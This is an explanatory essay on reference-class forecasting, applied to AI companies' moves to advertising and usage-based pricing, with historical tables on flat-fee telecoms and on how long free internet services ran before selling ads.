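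The analysts were right. Amazon's reported sales rose 20 per cent, from $232.9 billion in 2018 to about $280.5 billion in 2019, a figure neither paper gives. After inflation, which is how the researchers measured growth in the class, the rise was about 18 per cent, higher than roughly five in six of the neighbours. With an *r* of 0.6, Kahneman and Tversky's correction shrinks the middle of the analysts' range (18.4 per cent) towards the class mean of 4.9 per cent, giving 13.0 per cent. That forecast would have been worse than any of the analysts' own.

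One result doesn't discredit the class, since a sixth of companies should do that well. The more serious problem is that the class reflected little about Amazon in particular. The researchers ran the same exercise for 3M, the maker of tape and industrial products, and got a median of 3.3 per cent and a similar spread. Observers already knew in 2018 that Amazon was growing much faster than 3M, but the change in margin hardly distinguished them.

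Theising's test couldn't detect when a class groups dissimilar firms, because it measures calibration over many firms. If growth behaved the same way every year, the class of all firms would pass perfectly and yet give a start-up and a railway the same forecast. A useful class must also be sharp, meaning that its outcomes lie close together. Theising acknowledges that he looked for calibration and did not try to maximise sharpness. He couldn't score every method on the same forecasts because too many companies lacked some of the data.

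For Amazon, the method that was best calibrated on the test gave investors a less sharp forecast than the simpler method did. The combined features gave a class of 1,073 cases, of which 11 per cent shrank by a quarter or more and 12 per cent grew by more than 45 per cent. The standard deviation was 48 points, compared with 14 for the class based on margins alone and 32 for all firms in the data.

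The follow-up does suggest a remedy for companies with a long record. Theising compared Amazon's growth with its class for every starting year from 1995 to 2017. Amazon was far above its class in the first three years, growing 2,891 per cent from 1995 to 1996, but was close to the 75th percentile in most later years. A forecaster who noticed this could have used the 75th percentile of the 2018 class instead of the median, and so forecast growth of about 16 per cent. This remedy doesn't yet suit OpenAI and Anthropic, which are still at the early stage when Amazon's class was no guide to its growth.

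### Features for AI products

The label "AI company" works much like an industry code. It covers both a laboratory whose assistant has a billion users, most of whom don't pay, and a small firm that resells the laboratory's models to lawyers for a monthly fee. "Tech platform" is just as weak a label, since it covers search engines funded by advertising and app stores funded by commissions.

Even similar AI products earn money differently. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) lists ads below ChatGPT's answers, ads around and within Google's AI Overviews (the AI summaries in its search results), and none in Claude. According to Fortune (2026), as of January 2026 Google sold ads in AI Overviews but not in its Gemini app. A class of Google's AI products would therefore also have mixed products with and without ads.

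The backtest gives a reason to look for features that describe how a business works, but it covered sales growth, so labels may still help predict who will adopt advertising. For a business-model shift, the natural candidates are pressures that could make managers change how the business makes money. Nobody has backtested the five features below on such shifts, so the case for them rests on how they could cause a change.

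The cost of serving one more user matters because it determines how much a free plan costs the company. A social network spends very little on an extra user, while an assistant has to run a large model for every answer. Fortune cited these high running costs as a reason many in the industry saw ads in ChatGPT as inevitable. High running costs make ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude less like Facebook and more like music streaming services, which have to pay for the music their free listeners hear. The cost of serving users matters even more when forecasting whether flat subscriptions will survive. If heavy users cost far more than light ones, the relevant past cases include mobile data plans and other services that had the same problem.

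Public figures on the cost of serving one more user are poor. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times its spending on compute and infrastructure, down from 2.08 times in the second. That spending covers more than answering customers' requests, so the ratio doesn't show the cost of one more user. A forecaster can safely class all three assistants as expensive to serve, but can't rank them by cost.

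The share of users who pay determines how many people a company could show ads to without upsetting its paying customers. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about one in twelve of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users paid in December 2026. The number of subscribers seemed to have doubled since February, but the February figure of 50 million left out business plans. *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (DoNews, 2026), a short Chinese news item, adds that ChatGPT had more than 9 million paying business users in February. When those users are counted, the paying share rose from about 6.6 to 8.3 per cent, which hardly changes which past services look similar.

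This feature groups ChatGPT with services that most people use for free and excludes those that sell only subscriptions, such as premium television channels. Claude probably belongs in a different class. In MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* (2026), an analyst at the research firm Emarketer says that Claude has a solid base of business users but can't compete as a consumer product. By that description, it most resembles business software, which rarely carries ads.

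A company that depends on outside capital is under more pressure to find new income than one that can pay its own way. In 2025 OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (2026), which relies on leaked figures. Fastline Marketing Group's *What the platform launched, what observers found* quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that OpenAI may have turned to ads so early because it needed more revenue. Hassabis is a competitor, but the figures support his remark. By this measure, ChatGPT belongs with free services from loss-making companies that lived on investors' money. Gemini belongs with the side products of profitable companies, since Google's advertising business brings in $265 billion a year and can pay for the app for as long as Google likes.

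Anthropic is harder to place. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's stock-market filing, reports that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. It also took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, so it seems to have little need for new income. But it had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, and *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) notes that its customers can leave at any time. A forecaster who measures need by cash in hand will put Claude in a different class from one who measures it by commitments. The choice should depend on the length of the forecast, because cash in hand is a better guide to the next year and commitments are a better guide to 2030.

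Buyer intent is what people reveal about their plans to spend money. Advertisers pay more to reach someone choosing a mattress than someone reading about the Romans. Search reveals a lot of intent because people type in what they want, while social networks must infer it from behaviour. In its marketing, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT resembles search or even improves on it, since users explain their goals and constraints.

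*Commercial Intent in Human-AI Conversations* (2026) examined 725,219 records of conversations with AI systems, labelled by purpose. Only 5.8 per cent were labelled "commercial" and another 0.3 per cent "transactional", though nobody had checked the labels. *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) cites a study of ChatGPT in which practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80 per cent of conversations. Some people who ask for guidance are about to buy something, but someone polishing a cover letter is of little value to advertisers.

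*ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* (Robinson, 2026), written for the marketing software company Evertune, reports that the share of answers with an ad ranged from 6.7 per cent for games to 17.8 per cent for home and garden. So on this feature ChatGPT belongs partly with search engines and partly with word processors. A forecaster of advertising revenue could use the two classes separately, applying search engines' revenue per user only to conversations in which people are shopping. The average conversation matters less to whether ChatGPT would carry ads at all, because even a small share of a billion people's conversations is worth selling to advertisers.

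Rivals' pricing limits what a company can do to its users. If another assistant of similar quality is free and has no ads, adding ads risks driving people away. In a survey reported in Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, 83 per cent of 409 users of AI assistants and similar tools said they would keep using free plans with ads. Forrester expected some of the others to switch to products without ads if these cost about the same. People don't always do what they tell a survey, but it is plausible that switching would depend on cost.

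In January 2026 ChatGPT faced free rivals without ads, so its reference class should include services that introduced ads while users had such an alternative. Services with no serious rival, or whose rivals all had ads already, are weaker evidence. The same feature makes ads in Gemini look more likely now that ChatGPT, the largest assistant, has them, because users who dislike ads have one fewer place to go. It also gives Google a reason to wait, since an app without ads could win users from ChatGPT.

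### Using the features

No past service matches ChatGPT closely on all five features, so the forecaster has to choose the one or two that matter most for the question. The share of users who pay and the need for capital are good choices for forecasting whether a product will carry ads. The cost of serving users, and how much it varies between them, matters most for whether a flat subscription will last. Buyer intent matters more for how much a product earns from ads than for whether it earns anything from them.

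Theising's result for combined features suggests that a class can also include services that match on any one important feature. That worked with tens of thousands of candidates, where the unsuitable ones made little difference. In a list of a dozen services, two or three bad matches can change the base rate a lot, so the forecaster should check each service.

The features also have to describe the product as it was before the outcome, as the backtest required. A forecaster reconstructing the question of January 2026 can't use OpenAI's figure of 100 million subscribers, which it didn't announce until December. For past services, the share of users who paid must date from when the company was still deciding, and that figure is much harder to find than today's. Features that are part of the outcome don't belong on the list either. Hiring an advertising sales team is one example, because nearly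 every company that does so goes on to sell ads, and by then there is little left to forecast.

For Claude, the features point to different classes. Its business customers and ad-free promise put it with business software, where ads are rare. The size of its commitments puts it with companies that needed every source of income they could find, many of which turned to advertising.

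## What should you do when two plausible classes give opposite answers?

AI companies sell most of their consumer products for a flat monthly fee, although a heavy user can cost them many times as much as a light one. Will they switch to charging by use? Telephone and internet companies suggest they won't, because customers have repeatedly pushed those companies towards flat fees. Cloud computing suggests they will, because cloud companies charge by use for much the same machines that AI runs on.

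### Why communications companies moved to flat fees

*The history of communications and its implications for the Internet* (Odlyzko, 2000) traces the prices of mail, telegraph, telephone and internet services. As each service grew, it usually got better and cheaper, and its pricing got simpler. America Online (AOL), one of the largest American online services of the 1990s, originally charged by the hour. According to Odlyzko, it switched to a flat rate of $19.95 a month in October 1996, while Tedium (2020) gives 1 December as the first day of unlimited access. Average use rose from 14 minutes a day in the third quarter of 1996 to 40 minutes a year later. AOL's network couldn't handle the extra use, and customers who couldn't get online sued.

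Customers often prefer a flat fee even when it costs them more. In the 1970s the Bell System, then the dominant American telephone company, offered households a choice of plans for local calls. Most stayed on the flat rate. Even among those who made almost no calls, typically more than 60 per cent kept it. Investigators found that people wanted protection from a sudden large bill, overestimated how much they used the phone, and disliked deciding whether each call was worth the money.

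Even very low charges reduce use. In an experiment called INDEX, 56 people had a week of free internet access and downloaded an average of 193 megabytes each. In later weeks they paid for each megabyte, at prices the researchers varied. The average fell to 143 megabytes at prices below 1 cent a megabyte, and to 64 at prices between 1 and 2 cents. At 2 cents a megabyte, the free week's downloads would have cost less than $4. Each of these averages comes from only about 14 person-weeks, so the exact figures are uncertain.

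Sellers can also earn more from a flat fee, as one of Odlyzko's examples shows. Alice wants two megabytes a month from each of ten websites. The first site is worth $0.40 a month to her, the second $0.80, and so on up to $4.00 for the tenth, for a total of $22. If her internet provider charges $1 a megabyte, each site costs her $2, so she visits only the six worth at least that much and pays $12. No other price per megabyte earns the provider more. A flat fee of $22 would earn 83 per cent more, if the extra traffic costs almost nothing to carry and the provider guesses correctly what Alice will pay.

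Experts have often predicted that flat fees could not last. A 1905 investigation of New York's telephones called unlimited service unjust to small users and financially unsound, but most of the United States kept flat-rate local calls for the rest of the century. *Some FAQs about Usage-Based Pricing*, an early argument for metering the internet, also complained that light users subsidise heavy ones. In 1999 the engineer Pravin Varaiya called flat-rate internet access unviable because a fifth of users produced four fifths of the traffic, but American households kept buying it. So in 2025, the argument that heavy users would make flat AI subscriptions impossible had a poor record.

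### Which past cases could have switched?

AOL moved from hourly charges to a flat fee, but the question about AI is whether companies will move the other way. Only services that already charge a flat fee can do that, and restricting the class to them changes the answer.

| Service | What happened to the flat fee |
|---|---|
| Local calls in most of the United States | It lasted through the twentieth century |
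| Local calls in Britain | The Post Office, which was losing money on telephones, began charging for calls around 1920 |
| AT&T WorldNet, an internet provider | In spring 1998 the $19.95 plan was cut to 150 hours a month, with extra hours at $0.99; unlimited access returned in early 1999 at $21.95 |
| US mobile data | AT&T in 2010 and Verizon in 2011 stopped selling unlimited plans to new smartphone customers; both offered them to everyone again in 2017, with slower speeds for some heavy users |

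Three of these four services introduced usage charges, and two of the three later brought back unlimited plans. *Internet Policy's Next Frontier* (Lyons, 2013) described the move to usage-based pricing in home and mobile broadband when the whole industry seemed to be heading that way. A forecaster could have used communications services in 2013 to predict metering and in 2000 or 2017 to predict flat fees.

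Four cases are too few for a reliable base rate, and they are probably a biased selection. Companies that drop their flat fee make the news more often than companies that keep it despite heavy users, so a list compiled from memory will contain too many switches.

The cloud class has a different weakness. Amazon began renting out storage and computing power in 2006 and charged by use from the start, so cloud computing shows that businesses will accept metered bills, but it doesn't show how often a company abandons a flat fee. The class fits the labs' APIs very well because they also charged developers by use from the start.

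The kind of customer matters too. Odlyzko points out that McDonald's gives its customers free sugar to keep things simple, while its own buyers negotiate hard over the price of sugar. Businesses tend to accept complicated prices when a few specialists can manage them, but prefer simple ones when many employees would have to make small decisions all day. An AI tool for a company's programmers falls between these cases because an administrator can watch the bill but each programmer decides how much to use.

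### What AI companies did in 2025 and 2026

Coding tools changed their pricing first. In June 2025 the AI code editor Cursor replaced the monthly allowance of requests in its Pro plan with $20 a month of the most advanced models at API prices. Customers could buy more at cost. Automatic code completion and requests for which Cursor chose the model stayed unlimited. After complaints, Cursor (2025) apologised for explaining the change badly and offered refunds for unexpected charges between 16 June and 4 July. Sawers (2025) reports in *Cursor’s new pricing structure explained* that another coding company, Replit, began pricing its agent's work by the effort each task took.

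GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, followed a year later. GitHub (2026) announced that all Copilot plans would move to usage-based billing on 1 June 2026. Until then, subscribers had a monthly number of "premium requests", and those who ran out could often continue with a cheaper model. Each plan now includes credits that are used up according to how much text the model reads and writes, with $10 of credits in the $10 Pro plan and $39 in the $39 Pro+ plan. Business customers still pay $19 or $39 per user, and colleagues can share their credits. Code completion still has no extra charge, but subscribers who run out of credits can no longer switch to a cheaper model.

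GitHub said that a quick question and a several-hour coding session could cost a subscriber the same, and that it had absorbed much of the rising cost. Agents, which work through long tasks on their own, had become the normal way to use the product. Neowin's *It's official* (2026) adds that Microsoft had temporarily stopped accepting new customers for several individual plans because use was growing so fast.

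General-purpose assistants changed much less. Anthropic introduced stricter weekly limits for Claude subscribers in 2025, according to Sawers, but subscribers still paid by the month. ChatGPT also kept its flat monthly plans. Salesforce, which had built its business on per-user fees, launched its Agentforce customer-service agents in 2024 at $2 per conversation. In 2025 it added an option to pay 10 cents per action.

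### Which class did better?

Cloud computing was the better guide to coding tools, and communications services were the better guide to assistants. This fits Odlyzko's account, in which flat fees work when extra use costs the seller almost nothing. An agent that works for hours costs a lot to run, and some programmers run several at once while others ask an occasional question. People who chat with an assistant also vary in how much they use it, but they have to read the answers, which limits their use.

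Odlyzko had allowed for this in *Network end users to pull down 2 gigabytes a day, continuously?* (2007), an email to network engineers in which he wrote that the trend to flat rates "can indeed reverse in cases of extreme asymmetry of usage". He warned that heavy users are often the most valuable, because on the internet of that time they supplied much of the material that attracted everyone else. One customer's long session with an AI coding tool does little for other customers, so companies have less reason to subsidise it. In the same exchange Mike Leber, of the network company Hurricane Electric, suggested that companies advertise unlimited service when about 99 per cent of their customers use little enough for the offer to be profitable. Agents probably increased the use of coding tools so much that this was no longer the case.

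Neither class was fully right about Copilot, which kept its monthly fees and added charges for use beyond what they cover. The closest precedent is AT&T WorldNet's 1998 plan, which had a monthly fee, an allowance and a price for each extra hour. The wording of a question can therefore decide which class seems right. For example, a forecaster should have said yes if asked whether Copilot would bill by use in 2026, but no if asked whether it would abandon its monthly fees.

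WorldNet's experience also suggests that the change may not last. Although only about 5 per cent of its users had been online for more than 150 hours a month, it restored unlimited access within about a year, for $2 more. Odlyzko guesses that many customers who came nowhere near the limit resented having one. If the cost of running agents falls faster than people's use of them grows, a company could win customers by offering unlimited use again, as mobile operators eventually did.

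### Is there a right class?

In this case the cost of extra use was a reason to prefer one class to another. Philosophers have asked whether a correct class always exists, and Hájek argues that no account of probability avoids the question. On the classical account, probability is the share of equally possible outcomes in which the event happens, so it depends on how you divide up the outcomes. If Copilot can either keep its flat fee or charge by use, the chance of charging by use is one half. If a flat fee with a cap counts as a separate outcome, the chance is one third.

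Other accounts of probability have the same problem. In the logical account, probability is how strongly the evidence supports a claim, which depends on what the forecaster includes in the evidence. In the propensity account, it is the tendency of a set-up to produce a result, so the forecaster has to decide which features of GitHub's situation belong to the set-up. If probability is just a person's degree of belief, the only requirement may be that the person's beliefs are consistent with each other. That avoids the problem by giving no advice, since 5 per cent and 90 per cent are equally acceptable. If beliefs must also match known frequencies, the forecaster again has to choose which frequencies.

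Hájek's remedy is to treat every probability as conditional. Copilot has one probability of charging by use given that it is a communications service and another given that it is a computing service, and neither is its unconditional probability. This resolves much of the philosophical puzzle, but the forecaster still has to decide which conditional probability to act on.

In *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue that making many predictions at once reduces the problem of conflicting reference classes, although statistics alone cannot settle an individual case. If two classes give different forecasts for thousands of loans, the lender can check which forecasts were closer to the actual outcomes. Forecasters of AI pricing have only a handful of products, so they have to rely more on explaining why a class should apply.

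### How far does the outside view reach?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, examined the limits of the outside view in *The Outside View's Domain* (2008), a dialogue between Plato and an invented critic. Plato argues that waking comes from sleeping, so life must come from death and souls must survive. When the critic objects that life and sleep are different, Plato replies that research favours the outside view and that every late software project claims to be different too. The critic asks why life shouldn't resemble a candle, which burns out and does not relight.

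The critic argues that psychologists tested the outside view on cases produced by similar causes, such as different textbooks. He thinks it works well for tasks that people have done many times, can't calculate in detail, and tend to be optimistic about. Detailed calculation works better when engineers understand every part precisely, which is how they could land a spacecraft on the Moon for the first time. Neither approach may work for something new and poorly understood. But people who argue about causes can at least make predictions that events will test, while two people who each insist on their own "obvious" class have no way to settle their disagreement.

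Plato could reasonably reply that if forecasters are allowed to argue about classes, every manager will choose the class of projects that finished on time. He could add that two people who agree about causes may share a mistake, and that a poor outside view can still be the best estimate available. Yudkowsky was arguing in part with the economist Robin Hanson. A commenter quoted Hanson's view that most ways of overcoming bias let an outside view overrule an inside one. Another commenter suggested using the outside view to forecast how much progress a small team will make on AI, but not how powerful AI can become.

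The pricing of AI products supports parts of both arguments. Forecasters had to consider causes before either class was useful, because Copilot looks on the surface like both a communications service and a computing service. But they also needed past cases, because people who reasoned only about costs had been wrongly predicting the end of flat fees since 1905. Those cases show that companies will bear quite large differences in cost to please their customers.

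Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, thinks the term "outside view" causes confusion. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), he lists things that people call the outside view, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods and doubting anything that sounds strange. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class. The other methods benefit from the good reputation of reference classes, although the evidence for base rates doesn't show that doubting strange claims works. He recommends dropping both "outside view" and "inside view" and naming the method instead. He also distinguishes a reference class from an analogy, which can rest on fewer cases and looser similarities.

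A critical reviewer of the post replied that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", and that the distinction had often helped the reviewer reach better answers. The reviewer would rather ask people what they mean than ban the words. Kokotajlo called this sensible but stood by his stronger version. Another commenter found the terms useful for distinguishing arguments based on patterns from those based on mechanisms, as long as nobody assumes that the pattern-based arguments are better.

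Kokotajlo's most useful point for someone forecasting AI revenue or pricing is the distinction between reference classes and analogies. "AI subscriptions will go the way of AOL" is an analogy. It becomes a reference-class forecast when someone lists the flat-fee services that could have changed and counts how many did.

### When the selection decides the answer

Counting doesn't help if the list is biased. Green and Armstrong, who found in an experiment that structured analogies improved forecasts of conflicts, later used the method to forecast the outcome of concern about global warming. They collected 26 past alarms about environmental harm, all backed by scientists, politicians and the media and accompanied by calls for strong action. They rated how accurate each alarm's forecasts had been and whether government action had helped, then applied a fixed rule to the ratings.

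In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, the statistician Gelman (2013) checked the two Green and Armstrong cases he knew about. He had done research on one of them, radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer. Green and Armstrong had scored the accuracy of the radon forecasts at −1, meaning the effect turned out to be the opposite of the predicted harm. That would mean radon in homes saves lives, which is a minority view. They gave the same score to the fear that power lines cause cancer, where Gelman thought the consensus was no effect, or 0. He also objected that both risks are limited in size, unlike the harm people fear from climate change.

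A commenter noticed that none of the 26 forecasts had been rated accurate. With that list, almost any rule, even one carefully fixed in advance, would predict that the alarm about global warming was false. The experts' opinions had already affected the data through the choice of cases and the ratings. Phil, another commenter, re-rated radon as an accurate forecast with uncertain or beneficial policies, which reversed the most important scores for that case.

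Someone who wants AI subscriptions to stay flat-rate could do the same thing without noticing, by listing AOL and long-distance calling plans and forgetting British telephones and mobile data. Even a fair-minded person would have trouble scoring WorldNet, which abandoned unlimited access and then restored it. It helps if two people who expect different answers compile the list together, or at least rate the outcomes separately and compare their ratings.

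### Listing and weighting the classes

It is usually better to use several classes, because picking one discards any information the others could add. The forecaster should write down each class and the cause that makes it relevant before looking up any outcomes. For Copilot, mobile data is worth including because heavy users strained the network. It is not enough that both are subscriptions, because gyms and magazines would also qualify.

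The forecaster needs to decide how much weight to give each class. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) uses reference classes for a very different question, the chance that superhuman AI would cause human extinction. It starts with equal weights and reduces them for classes that largely repeat each other. It departs further from equal weights only when there is a strong case for a particular class.

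Suppose someone asked in January 2026 whether Copilot would bill its subscribers by use within two years. The rates in this table are illustrative guesses, because nobody has compiled complete lists. The rate for communications services is lower than three in four because the switches happened over decades.

| Class | Reason to include it | Rate (%) | Weight | Forecast without it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
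| AI coding tools with flat plans | Same costs and customers | 70 | 0.4 | 25 |
| Flat-fee communications services | Heavy users strain capacity | 40 | 0.3 | 45 |
| Business software sold per user | Same buyers | 15 | 0.2 | 50 |
| Film and music streaming | Consumers like flat fees | 2 | 0.1 | 48 |

The weighted average is 0.4 × 70 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 15 + 0.1 × 2, or about 43 per cent. The last column drops each class in turn and rescales the remaining weights. Dropping the coding tools lowers the forecast to 25 per cent, while dropping any other class changes it by no more than 7 points. So the forecaster should spend most of the remaining time finding out how many coding tools there were and how many actually changed their prices. If dropping one class moved the forecast from 10 to 80 per cent, it would be more honest to report both figures and explain the difference than to give only the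 average.

Copilot did switch, so the 43 per cent forecast has a Brier score of 0.32, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 per cent. But picking one class at random, with chances equal to the weights, would have given an expected score of 0.38. A weighted average of forecasts never scores worse than the average of their individual scores, taken with the same weights. The best single class would have scored 0.09, but the forecaster couldn't have known in January which one that was.

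Critics sometimes call this kind of exercise reference class tennis, in which each side keeps answering with a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff responds that some classes will be more plausible than others, and that the spread of rates still shows what range is reasonable. Listing the classes also shows which ones a person has to rely on to reach a very high or very low figure. In the Copilot example, a forecast above 50 per cent requires giving more than a third of the weight to other coding tools.

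Classes that cover different periods can conflict in the same way. Beck, in *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, notes that American inflation exceeded 5 per cent in 15 of 73 years but in none of the most recent 30. A forecaster early in the pandemic could have started from a base rate of 20 per cent or 0. Beck suggests comparing several classes and perhaps combining them, and warns that a base rate of 0 is rarely sensible.

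### How to average

The method of averaging can matter as much as the weights. One of Freitas-Groff's classes covers what happened to other species when a more capable one appeared. The extinction rates, adjusted to cover 50 years, range from 0 to 67 per cent. Their weighted arithmetic mean is 6.69 per cent, about 13 times their weighted geometric mean of 0.524 per cent.

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. Freitas-Groff calculates the geometric mean from odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

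odds = *p* / (1 − *p*)

pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/*n*)

The forecaster then converts the pooled odds back into a probability. Multiplying gives small rates much more influence. Replacing 0.1 per cent with 0.001 per cent barely changes a normal average, but here it lowers the pooled odds by the same factor as any other hundredfold drop in odds would.

Three of his figures show how this works. About half of the species of megafauna (very large animals) died out after humans arrived. Humans are one of eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by the others, so he divided 50 per cent by eight to get an average of 6.25 per cent for a great ape. Dividing by the roughly 450 species of primate instead gives 0.11 per cent. The arithmetic mean of the three figures is 18.8 per cent, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 4.0 per cent. But all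 three figures come from a single observation about humans, divided by 1, 8 or 450 depending on which species the class includes, so the averages mostly reflect how the forecaster handled the reference class problem.

A single zero makes the whole geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces each zero with the next lowest rate. The result then depends on what that rate happens to be. His figures also need checking, because the geometric mean for deaths caused by current AI systems (0.139 per cent) is higher than the largest rate in the class (0.104 per cent), which is impossible. He describes the work as rough and reports both means so that readers can see the gap. Across all his classes, the 50-year chance of extinction is about 0.03 per cent with one mean and 4 per cent with the other.

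Whether to use the arithmetic or geometric mean should depend on why the classes disagree. If they reflect competing views of what kind of thing Copilot is, and each is weighted by the chance that it is right, the rules of probability lead to the arithmetic mean. If they are rough measurements of the same quantity, each wrong by some unknown factor, the geometric mean makes more sense, because it treats being ten times too high and ten times too low as equal mistakes.

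For Copilot the classes are rival accounts, so the arithmetic mean of 43 per cent is the better choice. The geometric method gives 37 per cent, but it is too sensitive to the rate for streaming services, the class with the smallest weight of the four. If the forecaster had set that rate at 0.01 per cent instead of 2 per cent, the arithmetic mean would still be 43 per cent, but the geometric result would fall to 26 per cent. A dozen streaming services are too few to tell those two rates apart.

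## How long did earlier free services run before they carried ads?

Free internet services took from two months to more than 15 years to start selling advertising, and a few never did.

### The timeline

The table covers 15 services, with ChatGPT added for comparison. All of them were free, although WhatsApp asked many users for about a dollar a year until 2016. Launch means the first release to people outside the company, even if only some could join, as when Facebook began with Harvard students. The first paid ad is the first message an outside company paid to put in the product, even in a small test. A plus sign marks a censored case, which is a service that had no ads when it closed or, if it is still running, on 5 December 2026.

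| Service | Kind | Launch | First paid ads | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Social | Feb 2004 | Apr 2004 | 2 |
| YouTube | Video | May 2005 | Aug 2006 | 15 |
| TikTok (outside China) | Video | Sep 2017 | Jan 2019 | 16 |
| Google Search | Search | Sep 1998 | Early 2000 | 17 |
| Threads | Social | Jul 2023 | Jan 2025 | 19 |
| Instagram | Social | Oct 2010 | Nov 2013 | 37 |
| Snapchat | Messaging | Sep 2011 | Oct 2014 | 37 |
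| *ChatGPT* | *AI assistant* | *Nov 2022* | *Feb 2026* | *38* |
| Twitter | Social | Jul 2006 | Apr 2010 | 45 |
| Vine | Video | Jan 2013 | None; closed Jan 2017 | 48+ |
| Pinterest | Social | Mar 2010 | May 2014 | 50 |
| Google+ | Social | Jun 2011 | None; closed Apr 2019 | 93+ |
| Telegram | Messaging | Aug 2013 | Oct 2021 | 98 |
| Signal | Messaging | Jul 2014 | None | 148+ |
| WhatsApp | Messaging | Nov 2009 | Jun 2025 | 187 |
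| Wikipedia | Reference | Jan 2001 | None | 311+ |

These are the commonly reported dates, and some could be off by a month or two. Google's 2004 stock-market filing, for example, dates its first ad sales only to the first quarter of 2000. YouTube may have shown a few banners before its first formal ad programme. Anyone making a financial decision based on these dates should check them against the original announcements.

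Eleven of the 15 services adopted advertising, after a median of 37 months (range 2 to 187). If the four that never did are included, the median is 45 months, by which time eight of the 15 had ads. The range then has no upper limit, since Wikipedia may never carry ads. OpenAI's 38 months is close to both medians.

| Kind | Services | Median months | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 1 | 17 | – |
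| Video | 3 | 16 | 15 to 48+ |
| Social | 6 | 41 | 2 to 93+ |
| Messaging | 4 | 123 to 143 | 37 to at least 187 |

The messaging median is a range because Signal still has no ads, so the full length of its ad-free period isn't known yet. The groups are tiny, and the labels are debatable. For example, moving Snapchat to the social group would lower the social median to 37 months and raise the messaging median to at least 148.

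### Services that are easy to forget

A list of famous names would probably omit two of these entries: Google+, Google's attempt to compete with Facebook, and Vine, Twitter's app for six-second videos. Brands paid Vine's stars to promote products, but Twitter never sold ads in the app itself. Without these two failures, the median for the whole list would fall from 45 months to 37.

Many smaller apps closed within a year or two without selling an ad, but few of them resemble ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users by January 2026. A forecaster could reasonably limit the class to services that also became very large, provided the same rule applies to services that failed. Google+ would probably stay in, since Google reported hundreds of millions of active users, but Vine might not.

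The table omits Netflix because it has never been free. Netflix began streaming in January 2007 and introduced a cheaper plan with ads in November 2022, about 190 months later. It is a poor match for the free version of ChatGPT but a good one for ChatGPT Go, a paid plan that also carries ads. The table omits Reddit because the date of its first ads is uncertain. Reddit opened a self-service system for buying ads in 2009, four years after launch, but probably ran some banners before that.

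### Small tests and general release

A company often shows its first ads, from a few chosen advertisers, to a small group of users long before it opens ad sales to all advertisers. The next table compares the first paid ads with a later milestone for seven of the services.

| Service | Months to first paid ads | Later milestone | Months to milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threads | 19 | Open to advertisers worldwide, Apr 2025 | 22 |
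| Google Search | 17 | AdWords, which let advertisers sign up online, Oct 2000 | 25 |
| YouTube | 15 | Ads laid over videos, Aug 2007 | 27 |
| TikTok | 16 | Self-service ads worldwide, Jul 2020 | 34 |
| Facebook | 2 | Facebook Ads, its system for targeting users, Nov 2007 | 45 |
| Pinterest | 50 | Open to all US advertisers, Jan 2015 | 58 |
| Instagram | 37 | Open to all advertisers, Sep 2015 | 59 |
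| **Median** | **17** | | **34** |

Using the later milestone instead of the earlier one doubles the median for these seven services. Facebook's figure changes most, because its 2004 ads were simple notices on a student website, and it took more than three years to build the targeting system that made it a major advertising business. The earlier dates are the right ones for predicting when a user will first see an ad, while the later ones are probably better for forecasting revenue.

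ChatGPT's figure varies less, from 38 months at the first American test to 44 at the August launch in five more countries. It is hard to say when the testing stage ended. MediaPost's *OpenAI Expands Advertising Pilot In 31 European Markets* (2026) still called the programme a pilot on 25 August. On 23 September, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to Southeast Asia and Taiwan* reported that the programme covered more than 60 countries. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* gave the total as 89 on 21 October, in the programme's ninth month.

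### Launch and mass adoption

The wait also depends on where the count starts. A service with a few thousand users has little to offer advertisers, so a forecaster might count from the month it reached 100 million users instead of from its launch. Facebook had been selling ads for more than four years by the time it reached that size in August 2008. Instagram got there in February 2013 and showed its first ad about eight months later. Telegram reached 100 million monthly users in February 2016 and showed its first ad 68 months later.

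According to a widely quoted estimate, ChatGPT passed 100 million monthly users in about January 2023, two months after its launch. OpenAI then went about three years without ads. Counted from 100 million users, this wait was over four times as long as Instagram's, although the two waits were almost the same length counted from launch. Counting from mass adoption makes more sense when the question is whether a company is under pressure to sell ads, because the cost of serving free users grows with their number.

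### Owners that already sold ads

Some of the services came from companies that already had advertisers, software for placing ads, and sales staff. Google's Gmail carried ads from its first day in April 2004. Meta, Facebook's parent company, began testing ads in Threads after 19 months, and ByteDance began testing them in TikTok after 16 months. These waits were short, but Google+ ran for almost eight years without ads in its stream.

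A rich owner can also afford to delay ads. Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, said in 2018 that it would bring ads to the app, and did so only in 2025. So an existing ad business makes it easier to launch ads quickly, but the company may still choose to wait.

### Why the waits differed so much

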